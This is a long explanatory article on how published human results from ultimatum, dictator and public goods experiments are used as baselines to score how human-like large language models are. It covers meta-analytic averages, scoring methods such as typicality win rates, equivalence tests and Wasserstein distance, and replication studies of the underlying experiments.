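# Can aggregate results from behavioural economics serve as a reliable human baseline for AI?

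## Which games and numbers make up the human baseline?

Behavioural economics studies how people actually make decisions. Much of its evidence comes from games that volunteers play for small sums of real money. Three have become standard: the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the public goods game. Economists and psychologists have run them in hundreds of experiments over about forty years, and social scientists now routinely quote averages from a few surveys of these experiments.

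Researchers have recently begun using those averages to judge how human a large language model (LLM) is. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that produces text. Researchers have it play the same games, and the closer its choices come to the published ones, the more human they judge it to be. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) cites the best-known surveys of the ultimatum and dictator games, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites those of the ultimatum and public goods games. The human baseline is the record of human behaviour in such a comparison. An anchor is the single published number or distribution that a benchmark uses as its human baseline.

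### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have a sum of money to divide, such as $10. This sum is usually called the pie. One player, the proposer, offers some of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

To find out what purely selfish players would do, economists start from the last move and work back, a method they call backward induction. Suppose offers come in whole dollars. A responder who cares only about money and faces an offer of $1 is choosing between $1 and nothing, and so accepts. The same goes for every larger offer. A proposer who knows this has no reason to go above $1, and keeps $9. (An offer of zero would leave the responder indifferent, which is why the prediction is the smallest positive amount.)

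Some experimenters ask responders to commit to a minimum acceptable offer, say $3, before they know the actual offer. The experimenter then carries out the deal if the actual offer is at least that high. This is one form of the "strategy method", so called because it records the responder's whole plan and not just the reaction to one offer. A selfish responder would set the minimum at $1.

A high offer in the ultimatum game is hard to interpret because the proposer may want to be fair, or may be selfish and afraid of a rejection. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of the ultimatum and dictator games, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. With $10 to split, an offer of $2 would therefore earn the proposer $8 less than half the time, or under $4 on average, while an offer of $5 that is sure to be accepted earns $5. So even a selfish proposer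 may choose to split the money evenly.

In the dictator game, the first player, the dictator, again has $10 and decides how much to give the second player, who cannot reject the offer. A selfish dictator would therefore keep all $10, a prediction that requires no backward induction. Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games in 1994 to separate fairness from fear of rejection, and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game.

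### The public goods game

The third game has more than two players and no fixed sum to divide. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, a survey written for *The Handbook of Experimental Economics*, introduces it with an example in which four students each receive $5. Without discussion, each student puts between $0 and $5 in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total contribution and divides it equally among the four, regardless of how much each gave.

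A player's earnings are then

payoff = e − c + m × C

where e is the endowment (the money each player starts with), c is the player's own contribution and C is the total that all players contribute, c included. The number m is the marginal per-capita return: what each player gets back for every dollar that anyone puts in. Doubling the pot and splitting it four ways gives m = 2/4 = 0.5. Economists call the game "linear" because m stays the same however much is in the pot.

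Raising c by one dollar lowers the first part of the payoff by $1 and raises C by $1, which returns m dollars. The net change is m − 1. Whenever m is below 1 this is a loss, and since C − c, the part that the others contribute, does not enter into it, it is the same loss whatever they do. With m = 0.5, a player who gives the full $5 always ends up $2.50 poorer than one who keeps it:

| The other three give, in total | Payoff from keeping $5 | Payoff from giving $5 |
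|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| $7.50 | $8.75 | $6.25 |
| $15 | $12.50 | $10.00 |

Game theorists call keeping everything a dominant strategy because it is a player's best choice whatever the others do. But each dollar in the pot returns m to each of the N players, here $0.50 to each of four, or $2 in total. The group therefore earns the most when everyone gives everything, which leaves each player with $10, compared with $5 if everyone keeps everything. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever m is between 1/N and 1.

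Experimenters often have the same people play about ten rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, selfish players who know that the others are selfish too will give nothing in any round, just as they would in a single round. Nobody gives in the last round, so nobody can gain by giving in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The averages and the studies behind them

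People depart from the selfish prediction in all three games, and the anchors record by how much.

The usual source for the ultimatum game is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers, covering 25 countries. Benchmarks cite the journal version, published in 2004. The meta-analysis includes only standard games played for real money, and excludes experiments with groups as players or with only two or three possible offers. The earliest paper included is the original ultimatum experiment by Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze in 1982, in which proposers offered 36.7% on average. Across all 75 results, the mean offer was 40.4% of the pie. Responders rejected 16.2% of offers, based on 66 results, because papers that use the strategy method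 often report only the average minimum acceptable offer. The experiments were typically small, with a median pie of $10 and an average of about 32 pairs of players per result.

The source for the dictator game is Christoph Engel's *Dictator games: A meta study* (2011). According to Cochard and Flage's *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2023), Engel found that dictators gave 28.3% of the endowment on average and that 64% of them gave something. If the average includes the dictators who gave nothing, and if both figures describe the same people, those who gave something gave about 44% on average. Grech, Nax and Soos re-examined Engel's data in *Incentivization matters* (2022) and counted 620 treatments (versions of the experiment) from 131 studies published up to 2010. Of these treatments, 498 have a mean, and 445 also have the measure of precision that Engel's main analysis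 requires. Flage's *Taking games* (2025), which uses 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions, reports a similar figure for giving in the dictator game, about 27.5%.

The baseline for public goods games is less precise because Ledyard's survey, a narrative review whose main part covers about 40 papers, gives a rule of thumb instead of a pooled estimate. In the four-student game, total contributions are generally between $8 and $12 of the possible $20, or 40% to 60%. A 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas, which Ledyard sets out round by round, shows the decline over time. Players contributed 51% of their money in the first round and 37% in the tenth.

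The other survey that benchmarks cite, Zelmer's *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (2003), is a meta-analysis of 27 studies, selected from 349 candidates and covering 711 groups of players. Zelmer wanted to find out which features of an experiment raise or lower cooperation. For example, players contribute more when the marginal per-capita return is higher or when they can communicate, and less when they have played the game before. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, provides a much larger dataset for estimating the level of cooperation, with 17,940 players in 237 public goods games from 129 studies. First-round contributions averaged 49% (95% confidence interval 47.2% to 51.0%) and then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, a pace that would bring them to about 27% by round ten.

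### How a meta-analysis arrives at one number

Someone doing a meta-analysis needs only the mean from each study and its standard error, not the choices of individual players. The standard error measures how far the mean is likely to be off simply because the study sampled a limited number of people, and it is smaller when a study has more players.

The simplest way to combine the means is to average them, counting each result once. Oosterbeek and colleagues calculated their 40.4% this way because the papers they collected seldom report how much offers varied within a study. Weighting each result by its number of pairs gives 40.5%.

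The more common method today is a random-effects meta-analysis, and Engel's main regression belongs to this family. It starts from the assumption that studies differ for two reasons. One is sampling error. The other is that the true averages themselves differ from study to study, because the players, the instructions or the sums of money were different. The standard deviation of those true averages is the between-study spread, written τ (tau). If study i has standard error s, its weight in the pooled mean is

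weight = 1 / (s² + τ²)

Suppose people give 20% in a large dictator experiment (standard error 2 points) and 35% in a small one (standard error 5 points). If τ, the standard deviation of the true means across studies, is zero, both experiments measure the same quantity. The large one measures it much more precisely, so it gets most of the weight and the pooled mean is 22%. If τ is 10 points, the large experiment is still more precise, but its estimate applies only to its own laboratory. The two then get almost equal weight, and the pooled mean rises to 27%. Analysts don't know τ beforehand, so they estimate it from how much more the study means vary than their standard errors can explain.

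I² expresses the same scatter as a proportion. It is the share of the variation between study results that comes from real differences and not from sampling error, roughly

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

with s now standing for the standard error of a typical study. An I² of 0% means that chance alone could account for all the disagreement among the studies, and an I² of 90% means that chance accounts for about a tenth of it. Because I² is a ratio, it goes up when studies get larger, even if the true averages lie no further apart than before. τ stays in percentage points of the pie, the same units as the anchor, which makes it the handier of the two for judging how far an AI's average offer lies from the human one.

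The 75 mean offers in the ultimatum data range from 26% to 58%, with a standard deviation of 5.85 points. If individual offers within a study have a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, which is a guess, a study with 32 pairs would have a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. That would put τ between 5 and 6 points and I² at roughly 80% to 90%.

The mean of the 75 results, 40.4%, is precise to within about 1.3 points either way, assuming the results are independent. But the true average of another experiment of the same general kind could easily fall anywhere from 29% to 51%, which is two τ either side of the mean.

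### Levels, treatment effects and distributions

Nearly all the numbers so far are levels, meaning how much people give, offer, reject or contribute under one fixed condition. One example is the 49% that players put into the pot in the first round of a public goods game.

A treatment effect is the difference in behaviour between two conditions of an experiment. Isaac, Walker and Thomas set the marginal per-capita return at 0.3 for some groups and 0.75 for others. Over ten rounds, players contributed an average of 26% at the lower return and 58% at the higher one, a treatment effect of 32 percentage points. Any other peculiarities of that laboratory and its students applied to both conditions, and they cancel out in the subtraction to the extent that they changed both averages by the same amount. The difference between Engel's 28% and the ultimatum game's 40% is not a treatment effect, because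 those averages come from different sets of experiments with different people. Forsythe and colleagues therefore ran both games themselves.

A distribution shows how many people chose each possible amount. In the dictator game, about 36% of people give nothing, and the rest give varying amounts. In Ledyard's public goods example, some students put in nothing, some put in the full $5, and others put in something in between. *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most proposers in the ultimatum game split the money equally. Since the average offer is 40%, the remaining proposers must offer well below that on average.

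## How do benchmarks turn human play into a score for an AI?

The simplest score is the difference between two averages. A researcher has an AI play a game many times, takes its mean choice and subtracts the anchor:

gap = mean AI choice − human anchor

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) tabulates studies of LLMs in strategic games from 2022 to 2026. Most of these studies took their human figures from earlier publications instead of running the same experiment on people and LLMs. One of them, by Brookins and DeBacker, used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%, a gap of 28 percentage points.

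A gap is hard to interpret. An AI that always offers half the pie in the ultimatum game is about 10 percentage points above the anchor of 40.4%, even though half is the offer people make most often. An AI that always offers 40% has a gap of almost zero, even if few people make that offer. The formula also provides no way to judge whether 10 points is a lot.

### Is the AI's choice common among people?

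*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) scored each choice by how common it is among human players. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal that a human judge should question a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, but the paper used a calculation instead of a judge.

The human baseline consists of 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played on MobLab, a platform for running economics experiments in classrooms. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same instructions in 30 separate sessions for each of eight roles. Four of the roles come from the ultimatum, dictator and public goods games. Two come from the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a banker, the experimenter triples it, and the banker decides how much to return. The other two come from the prisoner's dilemma and the bomb risk game, in which a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and is paid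 for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb.

The score works as follows. Let p(x) be the share of people who chose x. Draw one choice at random from the AI's sessions, call it a, and one from the human data, call it h. Then compare how common the two choices are among people:

- if p(a) > p(h), the AI's choice is the more typical one and the AI wins
- if p(a) = p(h), usually because both made the same choice, it is a tie
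- if p(a) < p(h), the AI loses

With q(a) for the share of the AI's sessions that ended in choice a, the win rate is

win rate = sum of q(a) × p(h) over all pairs in which p(a) > p(h)

In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, 45.1% of people cooperated and 54.9% defected, which makes defection the more typical choice. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of its sessions. It lost when it cooperated and the human defected, which happens in 0.917 × 0.549 = 50.3% of pairs. It won when it defected and the human cooperated, which happens in 0.083 × 0.451 = 3.8% of pairs. The other 45.9% were ties.

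For comparison, Mei and colleagues also matched random humans against each other. Wins and losses must balance in these matches, and across the eight roles each came to 39.5%; the rest were ties. GPT-4 won 45.2% and lost 31.3%, so its choices were on average more typical of people than a random person's. It therefore passed the test, while GPT-3.5, which won 30.0% and lost 45.3%, failed. GPT-4 won more often than it lost in five of the eight roles, and GPT-3.5 did so in two.

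| Role | GPT-4 wins | Ties | GPT-4 loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 46% | 21% | 34% |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Ultimatum responder | 39% | 19% | 43% |
| Trust game investor | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Trust game banker | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| Public goods game | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| Bomb risk game | 66% | 19% | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4% | 46% | 50% |

An AI can score as more human than a real person. As the proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered exactly half in all 30 sessions. About a third of people did the same, more than made any other offer, so GPT-4 tied with them and beat everyone else. A randomly chosen person sometimes makes an unusual offer and loses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that an AI gets the highest possible score by always making the most common human choice, even though no human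 population behaves that way.

Mei and colleagues were aware of this, and describe an alternative in a footnote. A judge who also knows how the AI usually plays could weigh p(x) against q(x), starting from even odds:

probability that x came from a human = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the offer of half, p is 0.34 and q is 1. The probability that a human made the offer is therefore about 25%, so the judge would correctly attribute it to GPT-4. Mei and colleagues preferred the first rule because Turing's judge has no such knowledge of the machine.

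Both models are now several generations old. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with models available in July 2024, collecting 50 responses per role and using the same human data. Llama 3.1 405B did best, with 46.4% wins and 24.1% losses. Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o won slightly more often than they lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 36.3% and lost 43.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 29.9% and lost 52.9%, partly because it often offered $90 or more out of $100 in the ultimatum game. Xie and colleagues write that all five models show a remarkable ability to pass. That is generous to Gemini 1.5 Pro, because its win rate was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, which had failed.

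### Is the AI's average close enough?

Measuring typicality requires the full human data, which few experimenters have on this scale. Raad Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark, presented in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026), goes back to published averages. It measures the gap between the AI's result and the human average, and sets in advance how large a gap still counts as a match.

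An ordinary significance test is a poor tool for this. It starts from the assumption that the AI and people have the same average and looks for evidence against it. If the AI plays only a few games, the evidence will be weak, and a researcher could mistake the lack of a significant difference for a match. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the averages differ by at least some margin ε, and the AI passes only if the data rule that out. In SILICA:

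pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −ε and +ε

The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the rule is equivalent to two tests at the 5% level. One checks that the gap is above −ε, and the other checks that it is below +ε.

In the ultimatum game, Llama 3.1 8B offered 47% of the pie on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points across six runs of 50 games each. The 90% interval for its gap from the human anchor is roughly 5.4 to 8.6 points, which is above SILICA's 5-point margin for ultimatum offers, so the model fails. In the first round of the public goods game, it contributed 55% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across 30 runs. The human anchor is 50%, and the interval for the gap is about 2 to 8 points, which is within the 10-point margin, so the model passes.

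Bin Tareaf ran twelve models, one of which completed too few public goods games to count:

| Measure | Human anchor | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offers | 40% | ±5 points | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator giving | 28% | ±5 points | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, first round | 50% | ±10 points | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, tenth round | 15% | ±10 points | 0 of 11 |

These counts depend heavily on the margins. The eight models that passed in the first round had averages from 40% to 57%, and the one at 40% was right at the edge. In the ultimatum game, seven of the twelve models offered between 47% and 51%, and all seven would have had a good chance of passing there too if the margin had been a little over 10 points. Bin Tareaf did, however, deposit the margins publicly about three hours before the first run, so they could not be adjusted to suit the results.

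The formula also treats the anchor as an exact number. For ultimatum offers, the ordinary spread among human studies (τ) is 5 to 6 points, slightly wider than a 5-point margin.

The failure in the last round is harder to attribute to the margin. Human contributions decline over the rounds, but seven of the eleven models contributed more in the tenth round than in the first, three contributed the same, and only Qwen3-32B contributed less, going from 15% to nothing. The last-round anchor of 15% is low compared with the roughly 27% implied by Burton-Chellew and West's rate of decline, but a higher anchor would not make rising contributions look human. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program, with no language model, that contributes more when others do, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

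SILICA did not test the most capable models, so these results don't show how they would do. The twelve models it tested are small and open-weight (anyone can download and run them), chosen to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Extrapolating from them would be risky even to other models from the same developer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, cooperated in all of them.

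### How far apart are the two distributions?

An average can match while hardly any individual choice does. Suppose half of all dictators give nothing and the other half give $50, and an AI always gives $25. The gap is zero. To turn the AI's choices into the human ones, however, half of them would have to move down by $25 and the other half up by $25. The average move, $25, is the Wasserstein distance. For choices in whole numbers it is

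W = sum over x of |F_AI(x) − F_human(x)|

where F(x) is the share of choices that are x or lower. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it can never be smaller than the gap between the averages.

SILICA uses this measure for a game whose anchor is a whole distribution. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 points. The best request is therefore one below the other player's, and people most often choose 17. Bin Tareaf divided W by 9, the width of the range, so that 1 is the largest possible distance. Among the Qwen3 models, the distance fell with size, from 0.637 for the smallest to 0.062 for the largest. The smallest model's requests would therefore have to move by 5.7 points on average to match the human ones, and the largest model's by about 0.6.

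Xie and colleagues calculated Wasserstein distances for the five models they had tested for typicality. All were between 20.5 and 24.0 from the human players. The four models other than Gemini 1.5 Pro were within 13 of each other, and Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 were only 4.5 apart, so these four resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The models also ranked differently on the two measures, with Llama 3.1 best on typicality but second to last on distance.

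This comparison may not be fair, because the human distribution comes from thousands of people who mostly played once, while the AI's comes from one model playing repeatedly. Mei and colleagues note that a single person who answered the same question 30 times might vary as little as the chatbots did. A small Wasserstein distance is therefore a sensible requirement for an AI meant to stand in for a population, but too strict for one meant to act like a single plausible person.

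*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (November 2026) applies both rules to newer systems. It compares specialised decision models with general LLMs, including Gemini Flash and Gemini Argon, on seven of the games that Mei and colleagues used. The decision models were 8 to 18 percentage points closer to the human distributions than the two Gemini models, but their win rate on typicality was 17 to 22 points lower.

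### Does the AI react to a change as people do?

All the scores so far compare choices within each game, so they can miss differences in how choices change between games. In Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 gave half as a dictator and offered half as an ultimatum proposer, both common choices among people. Its treatment effect, the difference between the two amounts, was therefore zero, whereas people offer more when the offer can be rejected. GPT-3.5, which failed the typicality test, did offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

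*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents HumanStudy-Bench, a benchmark built around such differences. It reconstructs 12 published psychology and economics experiments as text and has LLMs take the part of the participants. The experiments include Forsythe and colleagues' comparison of the ultimatum and dictator games, a trust game, and a well-known study of how people's choices change when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. For each of the benchmark's 45 hypotheses, such as "ultimatum offers exceed dictator offers", Liu and colleagues run the original statistical tests on the AI's responses and compare the result with the published human one.

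They compute two scores. The Probability Alignment Score (PAS) measures whether the human and AI data lead to the same conclusion about an effect. Its starting point is the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an effect given the data is B / (1 + B). Liu and colleagues then divide this between a positive and a negative effect, according to which direction the data favour. That leaves three probabilities for the human study and three for the AI, and the score is the chance that both fall in the same category:

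PAS = P_human(+) × P_AI(+) + P_human(−) × P_AI(−) + P_human(0) × P_AI(0)

Suppose the human data make it 98% likely that ultimatum offers are higher and 2% likely that there is no difference. An AI offers about the same in both games, and its data make it 10% likely that ultimatum offers are higher, 5% likely that they are lower and 85% likely that there is no difference. The PAS is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.85, or about 0.12. If the AI's data had instead given 95% for higher and 5% for no difference, the PAS would have been about 0.93. The advantage of the PAS over counting significant results is that it doesn't jump when a p-value moves from 0.049 to 0.051.

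The Effect Consistency Score (ECS) measures whether the effects also have the right size. Experiments record their results in different units, so Liu and colleagues first convert them to a common scale, mostly Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They then compare the AI's effects with the human ones across all the tests:

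ECS = 2 × cov / (var_AI + var_human + (mean_AI − mean_human)²)

Here cov is the covariance of the two sets of effects, and the variances and means are those of each set. The score is 1 if every effect matches exactly and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. An ordinary correlation would be too lenient because it can be 1 even when the effects differ in size. For example, if the human effects in three experiments are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the AI's are twice as large, the correlation is 1 but the ECS is only 0.44.

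Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four kinds of instructions, ranging from the bare task to a role with a full life story. Across the 40 combinations, PAS ranged from 0.359 to 0.589, and ECS never exceeded 0.292. A perfect 1 is not a realistic target, because human studies are also subject to chance. To account for this, Liu and colleagues simulated repetitions of each human study at its original size, assuming the published effect was the true one. These repetitions scored 0.848 on PAS and 0.972 on ECS, so even the best AI results fell short of 1 by much more than sampling error alone would explain.

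The results behind these averages varied widely. A quarter of the individual tests had a PAS above 0.9, and 31% were below 0.1. Where the human study found an effect in a particular direction, half of the AI results showed no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Where the direction matched, 54% of the AI effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. As with SILICA, most of the models were not the strongest available. They included GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are small or fast versions of larger products.

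Telling a model more about the person it was playing had little consistent effect. Asking it to act as a human participant lowered the PAS slightly on average. Adding an age, a gender and a background raised it by 0.034, though with only 12 studies that could be chance, and adding a life story made no difference on average. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, similarly found that a human-like identity was not enough to make an LLM behave like a human in dictator games. How well it matched people depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, in no clear pattern.

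The method of scoring also affects which AI comes out ahead. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a separate technical report on the same 12 studies and ten models, combines the individual tests differently. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest PAS in that report, while GPT-5 Nano has the highest in the other paper. A mixture of the ten models' responses does worse than the typical single model in the technical report, but better than nine of the ten in the other paper. Scoring may not fully explain this last difference, because one paper draws a new model for every trial and the other for every simulated participant.

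A score based on treatment effects avoids some of the problems with comparing levels, but Cohen's d, which the ECS uses, also depends on how much responses vary. If people offer 12 points more in the ultimatum game and their offers have a standard deviation of 20 points, d is 0.6. If an AI offers only 4 points more, but with a standard deviation of 2, d is 2. The AI's effect is a third as large in points but more than three times as large in d. LLMs tend to vary little in these games, which could be one reason why the AI effects in HumanStudy-Bench were more often too large than too small.

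The human baseline is again a published number, here the effect size from the original experiment. For the difference between ultimatum and dictator offers, Liu and colleagues give Forsythe's result as d = 1.58. Two of the three later sources they cite in support have values of only about 0.4. Neither is necessarily a clean replication, and one of them, the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, contains no dictator games. But if 0.4 were closer to the true effect, an AI that reproduced it exactly would appear to have missed three-quarters of the human effect.

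## Do the human results hold up when experiments are repeated?

Repeating Forsythe's experiment with the same instructions and enough new people could settle the doubt about the true size of the effect. Social scientists rarely used to repeat experiments, but in the past decade several large teams have repeated well-known ones, including some on cooperation.

### Treatment effects from leading journals

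Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments published from 2011 to 2014 in two prestigious journals, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *American Economic Review*. They chose one main result from each paper, sent their plan to the original authors and posted it online before collecting any data. They recruited enough people to give each replication at least a 90% chance of finding a significant effect if the true effect was as large as the published one.

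Eleven of the 18 replications (61%) found a significant effect in the original direction. If every published effect had been real and accurately measured, the expected number would have been 16 or 17. Of the seven failures, four had effects close to zero and three narrowly missed significance. Across all 18, the new effects averaged 66% of the original size, perhaps partly because journals prefer striking results. Results with stronger original evidence held up more often. Of the eight with an original p-value below 0.01, one failed, compared with six of the other ten.

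Eighteen experiments is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 36% to 86%. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds*, Bob Reed, an economist who co-founded The Replication Network, doubted that 18 studies can reveal much about the thousands of others in experimental economics.

Only four of the 18 clearly concern cooperation or fairness:

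- Ambrus and Greiner found that when players cannot observe one another's contributions accurately, allowing them to punish each other lowers their earnings.
- Friedman and Oprea found more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when players could change their choice at any moment during 60 seconds than when the same time was split into eight periods.
- Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes reverses a player's choice. People cooperated more when cooperation had a higher benefit relative to its cost.
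- Kuziemko and colleagues ranked people by how much money they had. Those in second-to-last place were less willing than others to give $2 to the person just below them.

All four results are treatment effects. The project included only experiments that compare behaviour under different conditions, and excluded those that compare behaviour with a theoretical prediction. Camerer and colleagues' example of an excluded experiment is a test of whether people in the dictator game maximise their money. The 61% success rate is therefore not evidence for or against the 28% anchor for dictator giving.

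Two years later, many of the same researchers repeated 21 experiments that *Nature* and *Science* had published between 2010 and 2015 (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*). The first project could have missed real but smaller effects because its sample sizes were based on the published effect sizes, so the researchers used larger samples this time. If a first attempt failed, they added people until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size.

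Thirteen of the 21 results (62%) replicated. The new effects averaged 46% of the original size, with the 13 successful replications averaging about 75% and the eight failures almost exactly zero.

Four of the 21 experiments involved people sharing a common resource or contributing to a public good. The table gives their effect sizes as correlation coefficients (r), where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum:

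| Original finding | Original r | New r | Held up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on how much to take from a shared pool helps to preserve it | 0.82 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Communication raises earnings from a shared resource | 0.63 | 0.34 | Yes |
| In unequal groups, seeing one another's wealth increases inequality | 0.20 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Encouraging intuition raises contributions to a public good | 0.14 | 0.03 | No |

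Three of the four held up, although two of those effects shrank by more than 40%.

### Does time pressure make people contribute more?

The result that failed to replicate comes from a 2012 paper in *Nature* by Rand, Greene and Nowak. They proposed that people learn in daily life that cooperation usually pays, so their first impulse in a public goods game is to contribute. On their account, people who stop to think realise that they would earn more in this game by keeping the money.

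The experiment in the table prompted some people to trust their intuition and others to trust careful thought. Camerer and colleagues repeated it with 2,136 people, about six times the original number, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The original authors objected that Mechanical Turk workers had become familiar with such games. They found an effect about as large as the original among the 367 people who reported no experience with anything similar. However, this effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.108), and they chose the subgroup after seeing the data.

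In another experiment in the 2012 paper, students in groups of four had to decide on their contribution either within 10 seconds or after waiting at least 10 seconds. Those who decided in time contributed 15.3 percentage points more than those who waited. But about half of the students given the 10-second limit missed it, and the analysis left them out. With everyone included, the difference was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 19.0, so there may have been no effect.

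Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues repeated this experiment with 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories across 12 countries (*Registered Replication Report*, 2017). Rand provided the original materials and advised on the design. The game followed the same rules as Ledyard's four-student example, except that each player received $4 or a similar amount in local purchasing power. All laboratories used the same computer script, translated where necessary.

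Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.4 points less than those who had to wait (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9). Among only the participants who followed the time rules, those under time pressure contributed 10.4 points more.

| Who counts in the analysis | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Only those who kept to the time rules | +15.3 points | +10.4 points |

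Which row to believe depends on whether one includes the people who missed the time limit. Among those under time pressure, 66% took too long, while only 7.5% of those who had to wait answered too early. The argument for excluding people who missed the limit is that someone who takes 20 seconds has not really decided under time pressure.

Excluding people who decide slowly undoes the random assignment. Suppose time pressure has no effect. In both conditions, a third of people decide quickly and contribute 75%, and the rest decide slowly and contribute 60%, so both conditions average 65%. If the researcher removes the slow people from the time-pressure condition only, its average rises to 75%, and time pressure seems to increase contributions by 10 percentage points. This could realistically happen, because Rand and colleagues had found that people who decide faster tend to contribute more.

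Including everyone has the opposite drawback of diluting any real effect. If time pressure raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the limit and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would be just over 3 points. But the replication was large enough to make even that unlikely, since its confidence interval ends at 1.9 points. A 10-point increase among those who met the limit would fit the data only if time pressure had also lowered contributions by 5 or 6 points among those who missed it. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the results are consistent with selection and no causal effect.

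This hasn't entirely ended the debate. A 2016 meta-analysis by Rand found an average effect of 1.3 points in time-pressure studies when it included everyone, and 4.3 points when it included only people who kept to the time limits. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes an experiment designed to prevent missed time limits, and reports that people did contribute more under pressure. It also notes that none of 12 earlier studies by researchers unconnected with Rand's group had found a positive effect. A small effect may well exist under some conditions. But a benchmark based on the published 15 points would penalise an AI that contributed the same amount with and without time pressure, even though people in the 21 laboratories did the same on average.

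### The same experiment gave 21 different levels

The replication is also an unusually good test of whether contribution levels are consistent across laboratories, since they all ran the same game with the same script on similar people, mostly students. The time-pressure effect hardly varied among the laboratories (I² = 2.7%), but the amounts people contributed varied a great deal.

With the two conditions combined, the laboratories' average contributions range from 47% of the endowment in a Spanish laboratory to 83% in a Hungarian one, with a mean of 61% and a standard deviation of 9 points. Sampling error explains only a small part of this variation, because each laboratory tested about 170 people and its average has a standard error of about 3 points. The remaining between-study spread (τ) is about 8.5 points, and I² is roughly 90%. If another laboratory ran the same script, its true average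 could easily be anywhere from 44% to 78%.

Nationality doesn't account for all of it. The five American laboratories alone had averages from 49% to 72%.

A laboratory's peculiarities cancel out in a treatment effect but not in a level, which helps to explain the contrast between 2.7% and 90%. But the contrast may make treatment effects in general look more consistent than they are, because an effect that is zero everywhere cannot vary from place to place, whereas a real effect might vary more.

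The mean of 61% is also well above the usual benchmark for the first round of a public goods game, which is 49% in Burton-Chellew and West's data and 50% in SILICA. The games are not quite the same, since these students played only once and knew it, while SILICA's models played ten rounds. Under SILICA's rule, a model matches people only if its average and the whole 90% confidence interval lie within 10 points of 50%. Of the 21 human laboratories, 10 have an average in that range, but only five have the whole interval within it, so the other 16 would fail the test.

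### Ultimatum offers in the classroom

A large test of levels in the ultimatum game comes from MobLab, the classroom platform that also supplied Mei and colleagues' human data. In *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) analysed 10,507 offers that students made between 2013 and 2017. About half came from one-off games, and the rest from repeated games with the same partner. Instructors could change the size of the pie and the number of rounds, but everyone used the same software, and 82% of pairs divided the default pie of 100 units. Most students played without real money at stake. Five of the six authors had financial ties to MobLab, but the data are public, so anyone can check the analysis.

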